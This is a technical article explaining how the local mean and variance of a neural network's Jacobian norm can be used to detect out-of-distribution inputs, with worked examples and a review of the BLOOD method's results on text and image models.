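# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the local mean and variance of a neural network's Jacobian norm

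## The detection problem and the two Jacobian statistics

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle may receive a picture of a house number, and the system using the network should reject the picture rather than label it a truck.

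Many detectors use only the network's output. Others use its derivatives, because a network may respond differently to small changes in a familiar input than to small changes in an unfamiliar one. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, describes this response at a single point, and its norm summarizes the matrix as one number. One proposed method adds small uniform noise to the input many times, computes the Jacobian norm at each noisy copy, and takes the mean and variance of those norms. Computing these two statistics requires no labels, retraining or examples of OOD data, but someone still has to decide which values count as suspicious.

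### Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with m classes ends in m raw scores, the logits z₁, …, zₘ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The class probabilities are positive and add up to 1, so no output stands for "none of these classes". Training pushes the probability of the right class towards 1 on the training images but doesn't directly constrain the output on other inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives "silent failures" as the reason a reliable classifier also has to flag OOD inputs. These are wrong predictions that are hard to notice because they carry high confidence.

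A large class of networks uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units with linear layers. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are an affine function of the input, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. Input space therefore splits into finitely many polytopes, called linear regions, with one affine function on each. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) identifies an input's region by recording a 0 for each unit that is off and a 1 for each unit that is on. The Jacobian of the logits is constant inside a region and can change only by jumping at a border.

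Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to show what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit is an affine function of α, so the gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The argument holds for almost every x, provided no region's matrix has two identical rows, a condition a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

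The theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and so can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues still tested the construction by scaling up images of uniform random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the MNIST network still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of them, and the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9%.

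The failure is milder on natural images. The same CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Confidence drops on the unfamiliar images, but not by enough to reliably tell which dataset an individual image comes from.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An OOD detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of such methods, uses the convention that a higher score means "more OOD", so the detector flags x when S(x) ≥ λ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the field's standard tasks and metrics and introduced its simplest method, which flags an input when the largest softmax probability is low.

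Researchers usually evaluate an OOD score with two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. It needs no threshold, and chance is 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can do fairly well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. With the top softmax probability as the score, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 85.0% on house numbers, but its FPR95 was 78.3%.

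Papers define FPR95 differently. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their false positives are ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD. FPR95 figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same positive class.

An AUROC far below 50% is also informative. Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images, within a small neighbourhood, to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence as far as possible. The AUROC on these images was 3.5%, which means the score separated them from real photographs almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score's sign would have given 96.5% but ruined the detector on house numbers.

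The difficulty of the task depends on the OOD data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (photographs of single objects from other categories) in the near group, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a judgment, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect in practice. On the ImageNet benchmark, the best method that leaves a trained ResNet-50 unchanged had an AUROC of 95.74% on far-OOD images and 78.17% on near-OOD images.

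Grouping inputs by content doesn't guarantee that the far group is easier to detect. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the softmax baseline did slightly better on the near group (80.27%) than on the far one (77.76%). Closeness to the training data also isn't the only thing that affects detection within the near group. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that hard-to-detect image artefacts are typically easier to detect when their colour resembles that of the region the classifier relies on. A new score therefore needs good results on both groups, since a good result on digits or noise is weak evidence that it will work on lookalikes.

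### The Jacobian norm

Let f be a function from Rᵈ to Rᵐ, where d is the number of input values (784 for an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels) and m the number of outputs. Its Jacobian at x is the m-by-d matrix J(x) with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The Jacobian norm g(x) is the Frobenius norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

g(x) = √(Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ²)

This number has a concrete meaning. Add to x a small random vector u with mean zero and covariance s²I, so that every coordinate has variance s² and no two coordinates correlate. To first order the output moves by J(x)u, and the expected square of that movement is

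E‖J(x)u‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ E[uⱼuₖ] = s² Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = s² g(x)²

The middle step holds because E[uⱼuₖ] is zero unless j = k. Novak and colleagues derived the formula for Gaussian noise, but it depends only on the noise's mean and covariance, so any other noise with the same mean and covariance gives the same result. The squared norm is the factor by which the network amplifies small noise with no preferred direction. If f gives the logits of a ReLU network and the noise keeps the input within one linear region, the formula is exact.

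*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies the same interpretation beyond classifiers, to networks that predict how a scene will develop. In every task examined, it finds a lower squared norm after training with Gaussian noise added to the inputs. So g can depend on how a network was trained as well as on the input it receives.

An alternative to the Frobenius norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any direction. It measures worst-case rather than average stretching and takes more computation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) scores inputs by the squared Frobenius norms of the maps between a network's layers, and gives the extra computation as the reason for not using the spectral norm.

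The Frobenius norm can be estimated without computing the full Jacobian. If the random vectors v in Rᵈ and w in Rᵐ have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, then (wᵀJv)² has expectation g(x)², and automatic differentiation computes Jv without building J. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) point out in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that an exact computation takes one backward pass per output, so ten passes for a ten-class network and a thousand for ImageNet. They instead estimate the norm by projecting the outputs onto a random direction. With one projection per image, training a small MNIST network with a penalty on the Jacobian took about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

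All of this leaves open which outputs f stands for. Hoffman and colleagues differentiate the logits, Novak and colleagues the softmax probabilities. The chain rule connects the two:

J of the softmax outputs = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) × J of the logits

With two classes, the matrix in brackets reduces to the factor p₁p₂, which is 0.25 when the classes tie and about 0.001 when one of them has probability 0.999. Saturation means that the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that their derivatives almost vanish, however steep the logits are.

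The choice between logits and softmax outputs has measurable effects. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, compared Jacobian norms with test loss across four families of CIFAR-10 networks and found a correlation of 0.414 for logits and 0.116 for softmax outputs. They were studying which networks generalise better, so the figures don't carry over to OOD detection, but they are a good reason to distrust any statement about "the Jacobian norm" that doesn't specify the outputs.

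### The local mean and the local variance

The norm g(x) describes the network at one point, or, for the logits of a ReLU network, in one linear region. A neighbouring region may have a very different slope. The two local statistics take in the neighbourhood. Draw u uniformly from the cube [−ε, ε]ᵈ, which means that every coordinate gets its own independent uniform value between −ε and ε. The half-width ε is the noise radius. Then

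local mean: M(x) = E[g(x + u)]

local variance: V(x) = E[(g(x + u) − M(x))²]

In practice one draws K noise vectors u₁, …, u_K, computes g at each noisy copy, and uses the sample versions

ḡ = (1/K) Σₖ g(x + uₖ)

v = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (g(x + uₖ) − ḡ)²

whose estimation error depends on K and on how exactly one computes each g.

V(x) measures how much the size of the slope, g, varies under the noise, not how much the network's output varies. A function with a steep but constant slope has a local variance of exactly zero because g is the same everywhere, even though its output changes a great deal under noise. The local variance therefore responds to the curvature of f with respect to its inputs (the size of its second derivatives) or, in a ReLU network, to differences in g between neighbouring regions. The sum M(x)² + V(x) equals the average over the noise of g², the amplification factor from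 the derivation above.

Computing the two statistics from K noisy copies of an input takes K times as much computation as a single Jacobian norm. For a ten-class network and 50 noisy copies, an exact computation takes 500 backward passes per input. Forouzesh and colleagues avoid derivatives by adding Gaussian noise to the input and measuring the variance of the resulting change in the output. This took 0.085 seconds in their comparison, against 1.165 seconds for the Jacobian, but it merges slope and change of slope into one number. *DUO* (2026), which detects OOD inputs with diffusion models (image generators trained to remove noise), uses a measure closer to the local mean. It uses finite differences to measure how internal features respond to small steps in random directions, then averages a summary of those responses over repeated noise draws.

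The other common neighbourhood besides the cube is the ball of radius ε, which gives much weaker noise in high dimension for the same ε. Each coordinate of a uniform draw from the cube has variance ε²/3. For a uniform draw from the ball, the mean squared length is ε²d/(d + 2). By symmetry, the d coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the covariance is ε²/(d + 2) times the identity. The formula for noise amplification holds for both shapes, with s² equal to the variance of each coordinate.

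Noise from the cube has a root-mean-square length of ε√(d/3). For an MNIST image and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.6, sixteen times the noise radius, and individual draws cluster tightly around this length. A uniformly mid-grey MNIST image has length 14, so the noise is more than a tenth as long as the image, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1. The typical noise length is 3.2 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, and 22.4 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A draw from the ball of radius 0.1 is never longer than 0.1, whatever the image size. The ball would need a radius of about 1.6 to match the cube's covariance on MNIST.

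A noise radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the shape of the neighbourhood, the number of inputs and the scaling of the pixels. Noise also pushes many pixels of a mostly black image below zero, outside the valid range. Clipping them to zero keeps the copies valid, but the noise then no longer has mean zero or equal variance in every pixel, and the size of the change depends on the image.

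### A case worked by hand

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three ReLU units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

and two logits,

z₁ = h₁ + 2h₂, z₂ = 2h₁ + 4h₃

At the point x = (0.60, 0.48), the first two units are on and the third is off. The Jacobian of the logits has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), so g(x) = √(1 + 4 + 4 + 0) = 3. Once x₂ passes 0.5, the third unit switches on and the second row becomes (2, 4), so the norm rises to √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The line x₂ = 0.5 is the border between two linear regions, and x lies 0.02 below it.

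This example uses a noise radius of 0.1 and four noise vectors. The last column gives the Jacobian norm of the softmax outputs at the same noisy copies of the input.

| Noise u | Noisy copy x + u | g, logits | g, softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, −0.03) | (0.65, 0.45) | 3 | 0.778 |
| (−0.08, 0.06) | (0.52, 0.54) | 5 | 0.760 |
| (0.02, −0.09) | (0.62, 0.39) | 3 | 0.786 |
| (−0.04, 0.01) | (0.56, 0.49) | 3 | 0.757 |

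For the logits, the sample mean is (3 + 5 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3.5. The deviations are −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their squares sum to 3, and dividing by K − 1 = 3 gives a sample variance of 1.0. This network is small enough that we can also compute the exact values. A copy crosses the border when u₂ exceeds 0.02, which happens with probability 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. The local mean is therefore 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and the local variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (5 − 3)² = 0.96.

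With a noise radius below 0.02, no copy would reach the border, so the same network at the same point would have a local mean of exactly 3 and a local variance of exactly 0. Both statistics therefore depend on the noise radius as well as the input.

In the softmax column, the mean is 0.770 and the standard deviation is about 0.014, less than 2% of the mean, compared with 29% for the logits. With two classes, the softmax Jacobian depends on the logit Jacobian only through the difference between its two rows. That difference is (−1, 2) below the border and (−1, −2) above it. These vectors point in different directions but have the same length, so crossing the border doesn't change the norm. The lengths are equal only because of the weights chosen, but the example shows that a network's Jacobian norm can have a large local variance for the logits and almost none for the softmax outputs.

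### Which values to flag

These definitions do not specify which values of the local mean indicate an OOD input. A detector may flag high values, low values, or both. To flag both, it measures how far the local mean lies from its usual value on ID data. Suppose that ID inputs have local means between 3 and 4, while half of the OOD inputs have local means near 1 and the other half near 8. The local mean then has an AUROC of 50% whether the detector flags high or low values, but its distance from 3.5 separates the two groups completely. The same three options apply to the local variance, and a detector that uses both statistics has to choose one for each.

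ID data alone are enough to set a threshold that 95% of ID inputs pass, or to find the usual values for a two-sided rule. Predicting on which side the OOD inputs will fall requires either a theory or some OOD examples. If those examples are the test data, the evaluation overstates the method's performance, because choosing the better sign for the score after seeing the results guarantees an AUROC of at least 50%. Zhang and colleagues tune such decisions on separate OOD validation images, from categories that don't occur in the test sets.

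Researchers disagree about whether networks are more sensitive to in-distribution or OOD inputs. Novak and colleagues measured smaller Jacobian norms near the training data, and Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found higher sensitivity on OOD inputs. However, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) relies on the gradients of the log-softmax scores being larger for in-distribution images.

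## The view that networks are smoother around familiar inputs

On this view, training makes a network's output change more slowly around inputs that resemble the training data than around other inputs. A detector based on it flags inputs where the Jacobian norm is high, or where the norm's local mean and variance are both high. The idea fits classification, because a photograph of a dog almost always still shows a dog after a slight shift or a little sensor noise. A network that has learned the task well should therefore give nearly the same answer for all such versions. Training imposes no similar requirement around kinds of input that the network has never seen.

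### What the view assumes

Getting from this idea to a working detector takes four assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

The basic one is that training flattens the function near the data. For one kind of training this follows directly from the formula for noise amplification. Suppose that training minimises the squared error between the output and a target y, and that every training input carries noise u with mean zero and covariance s²I. To first order,

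E‖f(x + u) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + s² g(x)²

because the cross term averages to zero. Training on noisy inputs therefore penalises the squared Jacobian norm at those inputs. Most classifiers train with a different loss and without pixel noise, but shifted or mirrored copies of the training images should have a similar effect in the directions in which the copies differ. In paired comparisons of networks that differed in a single setting, Novak and colleagues found lower Jacobian norms after training with such copies, and also after training on true rather than random labels.

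The flattening must also be uneven. A linear classifier's logits have the same Jacobian everywhere, so anything that flattens them near the data flattens them just as much on noise, and g carries no information about the input. A detector therefore needs a network flexible enough to be flat in one place and steep in another. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) offers a suggestive parallel by differentiating a network's final weights with respect to its initial ones. Many small changes to the initial weights persisted through training almost unchanged, and these had virtually no effect on the outputs for ID inputs but did alter the outputs far from the training distribution. These derivatives are with respect to weights, so the result is not direct evidence about g, but it does suggest that training fixes the function near the data and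 leaves it much freer elsewhere.

For the two local statistics, the noise also has to stay within the flattened zone. For example, an MNIST image might have g = 1 within distance 1 of it and g = 3 beyond that, while an OOD image has g = 3 everywhere nearby. Cube noise with a radius of 0.05 has a typical length of 0.8, so nearly all the noisy copies of the MNIST image stay in the zone and its local mean is about 1. At a radius of 0.1 the typical length is 1.6, so nearly all the copies land outside the zone and both images have a local mean of about 3. At some radius in between, half the copies of the MNIST image leave the zone, which gives it a local mean of 2 and a local variance of 1. The OOD image still has a local mean of 3 and a local variance of 0, so the MNIST image has the lower mean, as predicted, but the higher variance, contrary to the prediction.

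Finally, a single threshold requires scores that are comparable across all inputs, but uneven flattening is only a claim about neighbourhoods in input space. Suppose that half of the ID inputs belong to an easy class with g between 1 and 2, and half to a hard class with g between 5 and 6. OOD inputs that resemble the easy class have g between 3 and 4. Each is steeper than every easy input, as the view predicts, yet the AUROC is 50%, because every OOD input scores above all the easy inputs and below all the hard ones.

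If all four assumptions hold, OOD inputs have a higher local mean. If training multiplies g by the same factor c < 1 throughout a neighbourhood, it multiplies the local mean by c and the local variance by c², so halving all the slopes cuts the local variance to a quarter. But a steep function with a constant slope has zero local variance, so expecting a higher local variance on OOD inputs requires assuming that the network's slopes there are uneven as well as large.

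### Early evidence from handwritten digits

Novak and colleagues tested the flattening directly. They trained a network with 20 layers of 200 ReLU units on MNIST, repeated the training 128 times and averaged the results. The trained network classified all its training images correctly. They then measured the Jacobian norm of the softmax outputs along closed paths through input space.

The paths were ellipses of three types. The first type passed through three training images of different digits, and the second through three training images of the same digit. As these paths leave a training image, they run through blends of the three images that look less and less like real digits. The third type, a random ellipse used for comparison, passed nowhere near the data, although its points had the same expected length as the training images. Matching the length was sensible because these networks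 had no bias terms, so lengthening an input scales up all its logits and changes the derivatives of the softmax outputs even when the picture is otherwise the same.

The Jacobian norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses, but on the ellipses that passed through training images it dropped sharply near each image. It was also higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. The view predicts this difference, because a blend of two sevens is usually closer to a real digit than a blend of a seven and a two.

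Novak and colleagues also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along each path, which measures how densely the borders between linear regions lie. Like the norm, the count was lower near the training images. For another MNIST network, they mapped the borders formed by the last hidden layer on a plane through three training images, before and after training. In the trained network, the images lay in areas with few borders. The Jacobian of the logits can change only at a border, so fewer borders leave less room for local variance, although the count doesn't measure the size of the changes. Because the count depends only on the hidden units, saturation of the softmax outputs can't have caused the drop near the training images.

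The experiment only partly supports using smoothness to detect OOD inputs, for two reasons. First, the familiar points were training images, which the network had already fitted perfectly, whereas a detector has to recognise unseen ID images. Second, the unfamiliar points were blends of digits and random vectors, which are about as far from the data as inputs can be. Neither resembles the OOD inputs a deployed classifier is likely to receive, such as clean photographs of objects outside its classes.

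The same paper's results for individual unseen images are less clear. For each of four image datasets, it plots the Jacobian norm against the loss for 1,000 test images and five networks. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, which fits the idea that steepness indicates a likely error. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

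Novak and colleagues explain this with an approximation. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the logit gradients have about the same size for all classes and inputs, the norm of that class's row in the softmax Jacobian is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is as small at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.999, so a confident mistake gives as low a value as a confident correct answer. The plots cover only ID images, but the approximation suggests that an OOD input with a confident prediction should also have a low softmax Jacobian norm, which could make it hard to distinguish from an ID input. Hein and colleagues showed that such OOD inputs arise easily.

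Differentiating the logits avoids saturation, but Novak and colleagues report that the logit norm was less predictive of test performance in their networks. Forouzesh and colleagues later measured correlations that favored the logit norm. Both studies compare networks with each other, so they leave open which norm better separates inputs within one network. Within a single network, Nguyen and colleagues measured higher sensitivity on OOD inputs, which agrees in direction with the MNIST ellipse results.

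### Autoencoders on random pixels

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code, then reconstructs the input from that code. Its output has as many dimensions as its input, so its Jacobian is square and has eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the Jacobian stretches a direction that it maps onto itself. For a perfect autoencoder, a small step along the surface formed by the data changes the reconstruction by exactly that step, giving an eigenvalue of 1, while a step off the surface leaves the reconstruction unchanged, giving an eigenvalue of 0. A well-behaved autoencoder should therefore respond to familiar inputs in a regular way, with a Jacobian far from zero.

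Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, trained autoencoders on MNIST with code lengths from 2 to 19 and compared the digits with ten datasets of images with randomly drawn pixels. On the digits, the average eigenvalue stayed near 1 and declined slowly as the code grew longer. On the random images, it varied much more from one code length to the next. The eigenvalues were also more spread out on a logarithmic scale for all ten random datasets than for the digits.

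The autoencoders were more regular on familiar inputs, but not always less sensitive there. At the longer code lengths, the average eigenvalue was lower on the random images than on the digits. Among the random datasets, the average eigenvalue was highest for the darkest images and lowest for the brightest. This is a reason not to compare scores freely across inputs, because overall brightness has little to do with whether an image is a digit.

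Agarwala and colleagues give a geometric example in which the response to a small change in input can be either larger or smaller off the data surface than on it. Their function projects every point onto the surface of a sphere of radius 1, which is the data surface. A small sideways step at distance r from the centre moves the projected point by 1/r times that step. This factor is 1 on the sphere, 2 at a point inside it with r = 0.5, and 0.5 at a point outside it with r = 2. A one-sided rule would detect only one of these two off-surface points, while a rule based on the factor's distance from 1 would detect both.

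None of this gives a detection rate, and the eigenvalue quantities only partly match the local mean and variance of g. The spread of eigenvalues within one Jacobian is different from the variance of g across noisy copies of an input, and a low average eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a low norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has two eigenvalues of 0 but a Frobenius norm of 10.

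### From smoothness to a detector: BLOOD

The most thorough test of the smoothness view as a detection method comes from language models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Fran Jelenić, Josip Jukić and colleagues introduce a score called BLOOD, for "Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution" detection. It applies to Transformers, the networks behind current language models, which turn an input into a series of increasingly abstract representations, one per layer. They reasoned that the network learns natural, gradual steps between representations for familiar text, and that these steps are less smooth for unfamiliar text because they don't fit it.

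BLOOD scores one text at a time. Each layer l of the network produces a representation hₗ, the vector for a special marker that stands for the whole text. In the models tested, this vector has 768 numbers. A function fₗ₊₁ maps hₗ to the next layer's representation, and its Jacobian is Jₗ = ∂fₗ₊₁/∂hₗ. BLOOD measures roughness at layer l by the squared Frobenius norm ‖Jₗ‖². The score is either the average over all layers or the value for the last step alone, and a higher score means "more OOD". Computing it requires the model's weights but no training data, which suits the common case where someone downloads a model without knowing its training data.

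Computing a full 768-by-768 Jacobian takes 768 passes of automatic differentiation for a single step, so BLOOD relies on the estimate (wᵀJv)² with random vectors v and w. To see why this gives the right answer on average, hold v fixed and write a = Jv. Then

E[(wᵀa)² | v] = Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ aₖ E[wᵢwₖ] = Σᵢ aᵢ² = ‖Jv‖²

since E[wᵢwₖ] is 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise. Averaging over v as well gives E‖Jv‖² = ‖J‖², which is the noise amplification formula with s = 1.

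The Jacobian from the worked example, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), has a squared norm of 9. Let the entries of v and w be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Up to an overall sign, there are four equally likely cases:

| v | Jv | w | (wᵀJv)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 25 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 2) | (1, −1) | 9 |

The average is 36/4 = 9, the correct value, but a single draw is unreliable. BLOOD averages 50 pairs of Gaussian vectors. For such vectors, the variance of one draw is between 2 and 8 times the square of the true value, depending on how evenly the Jacobian stretches different directions, so the average of 50 draws has a standard deviation of 20% to 40% of the true value. This error is tolerable when ID and OOD inputs differ by a large factor, but it would be a serious problem for the local variance,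 because the estimator's scatter would add to the real variation of g under noise.

BLOOD's score is related to g(x) but can't replace it. By the chain rule, the input-output Jacobian is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians, and a product can be small even when its factors are large. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and sets the second to zero, and the next layer sets the first to zero and multiplies the second by 5, each layer's Jacobian has a norm of 5 but their product is zero. BLOOD also adds no noise to the input, so it tests whether the network is smoother at familiar inputs but doesn't test the local variance.

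### Results on text

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text classification datasets. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied collection. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five training runs, for BLOOD's last-step score, the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation lies from the nearest class of training examples, taking the spread of the examples into account, so it needs the training data.

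| Dataset | RoBERTa: BLOOD | RoBERTa: softmax | RoBERTa: Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: BLOOD | ELECTRA: softmax | ELECTRA: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentiment) | 72.83 | 71.69 | 85.36 | 78.11 | 73.84 | 78.85 |
| Subjectivity | 74.66 | 74.55 | 93.47 | 77.41 | 78.17 | 81.59 |
| AG News | 61.95 | 73.57 | 82.63 | 80.28 | 76.80 | 86.10 |
| TREC (question types) | 95.30 | 96.20 | 96.74 | 98.90 | 97.26 | 97.54 |
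| BigPatent | 89.53 | 70.15 | 97.35 | 96.72 | 78.56 | 98.28 |
| Amazon Reviews | 93.20 | 89.06 | 98.35 | 91.66 | 87.74 | 95.47 |
| Movie genres | 85.23 | 75.02 | 95.12 | 90.63 | 73.83 | 92.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 72.02 | 77.49 | 90.68 | 82.47 | 76.45 | 89.13 |

Every BLOOD value in the table is above 50%, so the signal is in the predicted direction on all eight datasets with both models. No other detection test supports the smoothness view as strongly. BLOOD beats the softmax baseline in 12 of the 16 cases, by as much as 19 points on BigPatent with RoBERTa.

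BLOOD's gains look smaller when it is compared with two other methods. The energy score, which replaces the top probability with −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) and is just as easy to compute, reaches 85.84% on BigPatent with RoBERTa and 84.63% with ELECTRA. BLOOD leads it by about 4 and 12 points, respectively. The Mahalanobis distance, which requires training data, beats BLOOD's last-step score in every case except TREC with ELECTRA. The argument for using BLOOD is therefore strongest when the training data are unavailable.

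Results also depend heavily on the choice of layers. For RoBERTa, the average over all layers is close to chance on SST (50.56%) and Subjectivity (52.02%), and the last step alone does clearly better. The average is better by 16 points on AG News and by 12 on 20 Newsgroups. Jelenić and colleagues also fitted a weight for each layer on a small sample of ID and OOD texts. This improved the results in most cases, but it required OOD examples, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

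### Does training flatten the familiar region?

Good detection doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is correct. Jelenić and colleagues looked for evidence of the mechanism by measuring the distance between each text's representations before and after fine-tuning. If training concentrates on the familiar region, this distance should be larger for ID texts than for OOD texts. They computed the probability that it was larger for a random ID text than for a random OOD text, which would be 50% if there were no difference.

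In ELECTRA's last layer, this probability was between 76% and 99% on all eight datasets. In RoBERTa's, it was between 60% and 74% on the four simpler datasets. On the other four (BigPatent, Amazon Reviews, movie genres and 20 Newsgroups), it was between 34% and 50%, so the OOD texts had moved at least as far as the ID texts. Yet these four include the datasets where BLOOD improves most on the softmax baseline with RoBERTa.

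Their explanation is that a harder task forces larger changes on the whole network, which make the steps between layers smoother for ID texts and rougher for OOD texts. BLOOD scores before and after fine-tuning on Amazon Reviews show the steps getting rougher for OOD texts in RoBERTa. If the explanation is right, the assumption of uneven flattening needs correcting, since for some tasks fine-tuning makes the steps rougher for OOD texts instead of just smoothing them less. The before-and-after scores are better evidence for this than the distances the representations move, because fine-tuning could move every representation by the same large vector without changing any Jacobian.

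If hard tasks roughen the OOD side, as the sharpening account holds, BLOOD should get worse when the task gets easier. The simpler account doesn't imply this. Across the eight datasets, the all-layer score's advantage over the softmax baseline correlated with estimated dataset complexity, at 0.79 for RoBERTa and 0.73 for ELECTRA. Jelenić and colleagues then made three of the complex datasets easier by keeping only two classes of each. BLOOD's AUROC fell for five of the six dataset-model pairs. The largest fall was on BigPatent with ELECTRA, from 96.72% to 71.71%. BLOOD had led the softmax baseline by 18 points on the full task, but on the two-class version the baseline reached 93.23%, more than 21 points ahead. BLOOD also lost to the baseline on two-class Amazon Reviews with both models, but stayed ahead on the two-class movie-genre task.

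The BigPatent case doesn't fit well with the idea that ID texts stand out because training changes their region most. With two classes, the probability that an ID text had moved further in ELECTRA's last layer rose from 83% to 95%, while detection got much worse. Sharpening explains this better, but the comparison is confounded because dropping seven of the nine patent classes also cut the training set from 20,792 texts to 7,410. The 71.71% is also an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 16.41 points. The runs differed only in the random initialisation of the classification layer and the randomness of training, so the same model and data can give a good detector or a poor one.

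### Closer inputs and other architectures

The One Billion Word texts differ clearly from patents or product reviews. For near-OOD inputs, Jelenić and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the OOD texts belong to new classes. They trained on half of the 20 newsgroups and treated the other half as OOD. BLOOD scored 61.61% with RoBERTa and 62.49% with ELECTRA, below the softmax baseline's 69.46% and 63.17%. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the kind of text changes. They trained on film reviews and treated Yelp reviews of businesses as OOD, with positive and negative sentiment as the classes in both. BLOOD scored 62.70% with RoBERTa and 59.35% with ELECTRA, above the baseline's 54.26% and 42.96%.

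On the background shift, BLOOD did better than every other method, including those that use training data, but an AUROC around 60% is of little practical use. Both models classified the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews they had trained on, probably because the Yelp texts are longer and contain more cues. The models were also more confident on the Yelp reviews, which pushed several output-based scores below chance and accounts for part of BLOOD's lead. It is also doubtful whether a detector should reject inputs that the model handles so well.

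The semantic result counts more against the smoothness view. A new newsgroup uses the same sort of language as the old ones, so the network may process its texts through the same smoothed steps even though none of the available labels fits them. Smoothness around an input can show that the network has learned to process such text, but the text may still belong to none of its classes.

On images, BLOOD's results differed greatly between architectures. With a vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, its last-step score ranged from 89.07% to 99.58% against house numbers and photographs of bean plants. With two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, the same score was mostly near chance (50%), and for one of them it fell well below chance on the bean photographs, to 14.16% with CIFAR-10 and 23.54% with CIFAR-100. A purely linear last step has the same Jacobian for every input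 and would score exactly at chance, which may explain the values near 50% but not the much lower ones. Averaging over all layers gave the ResNets scores between 78% and 87%. Jelenić and colleagues attribute the difference between architectures to training the ResNets from scratch, so that more of the learning took place in the lower layers, whereas fine-tuning a pretrained Transformer mainly changes its upper layers.

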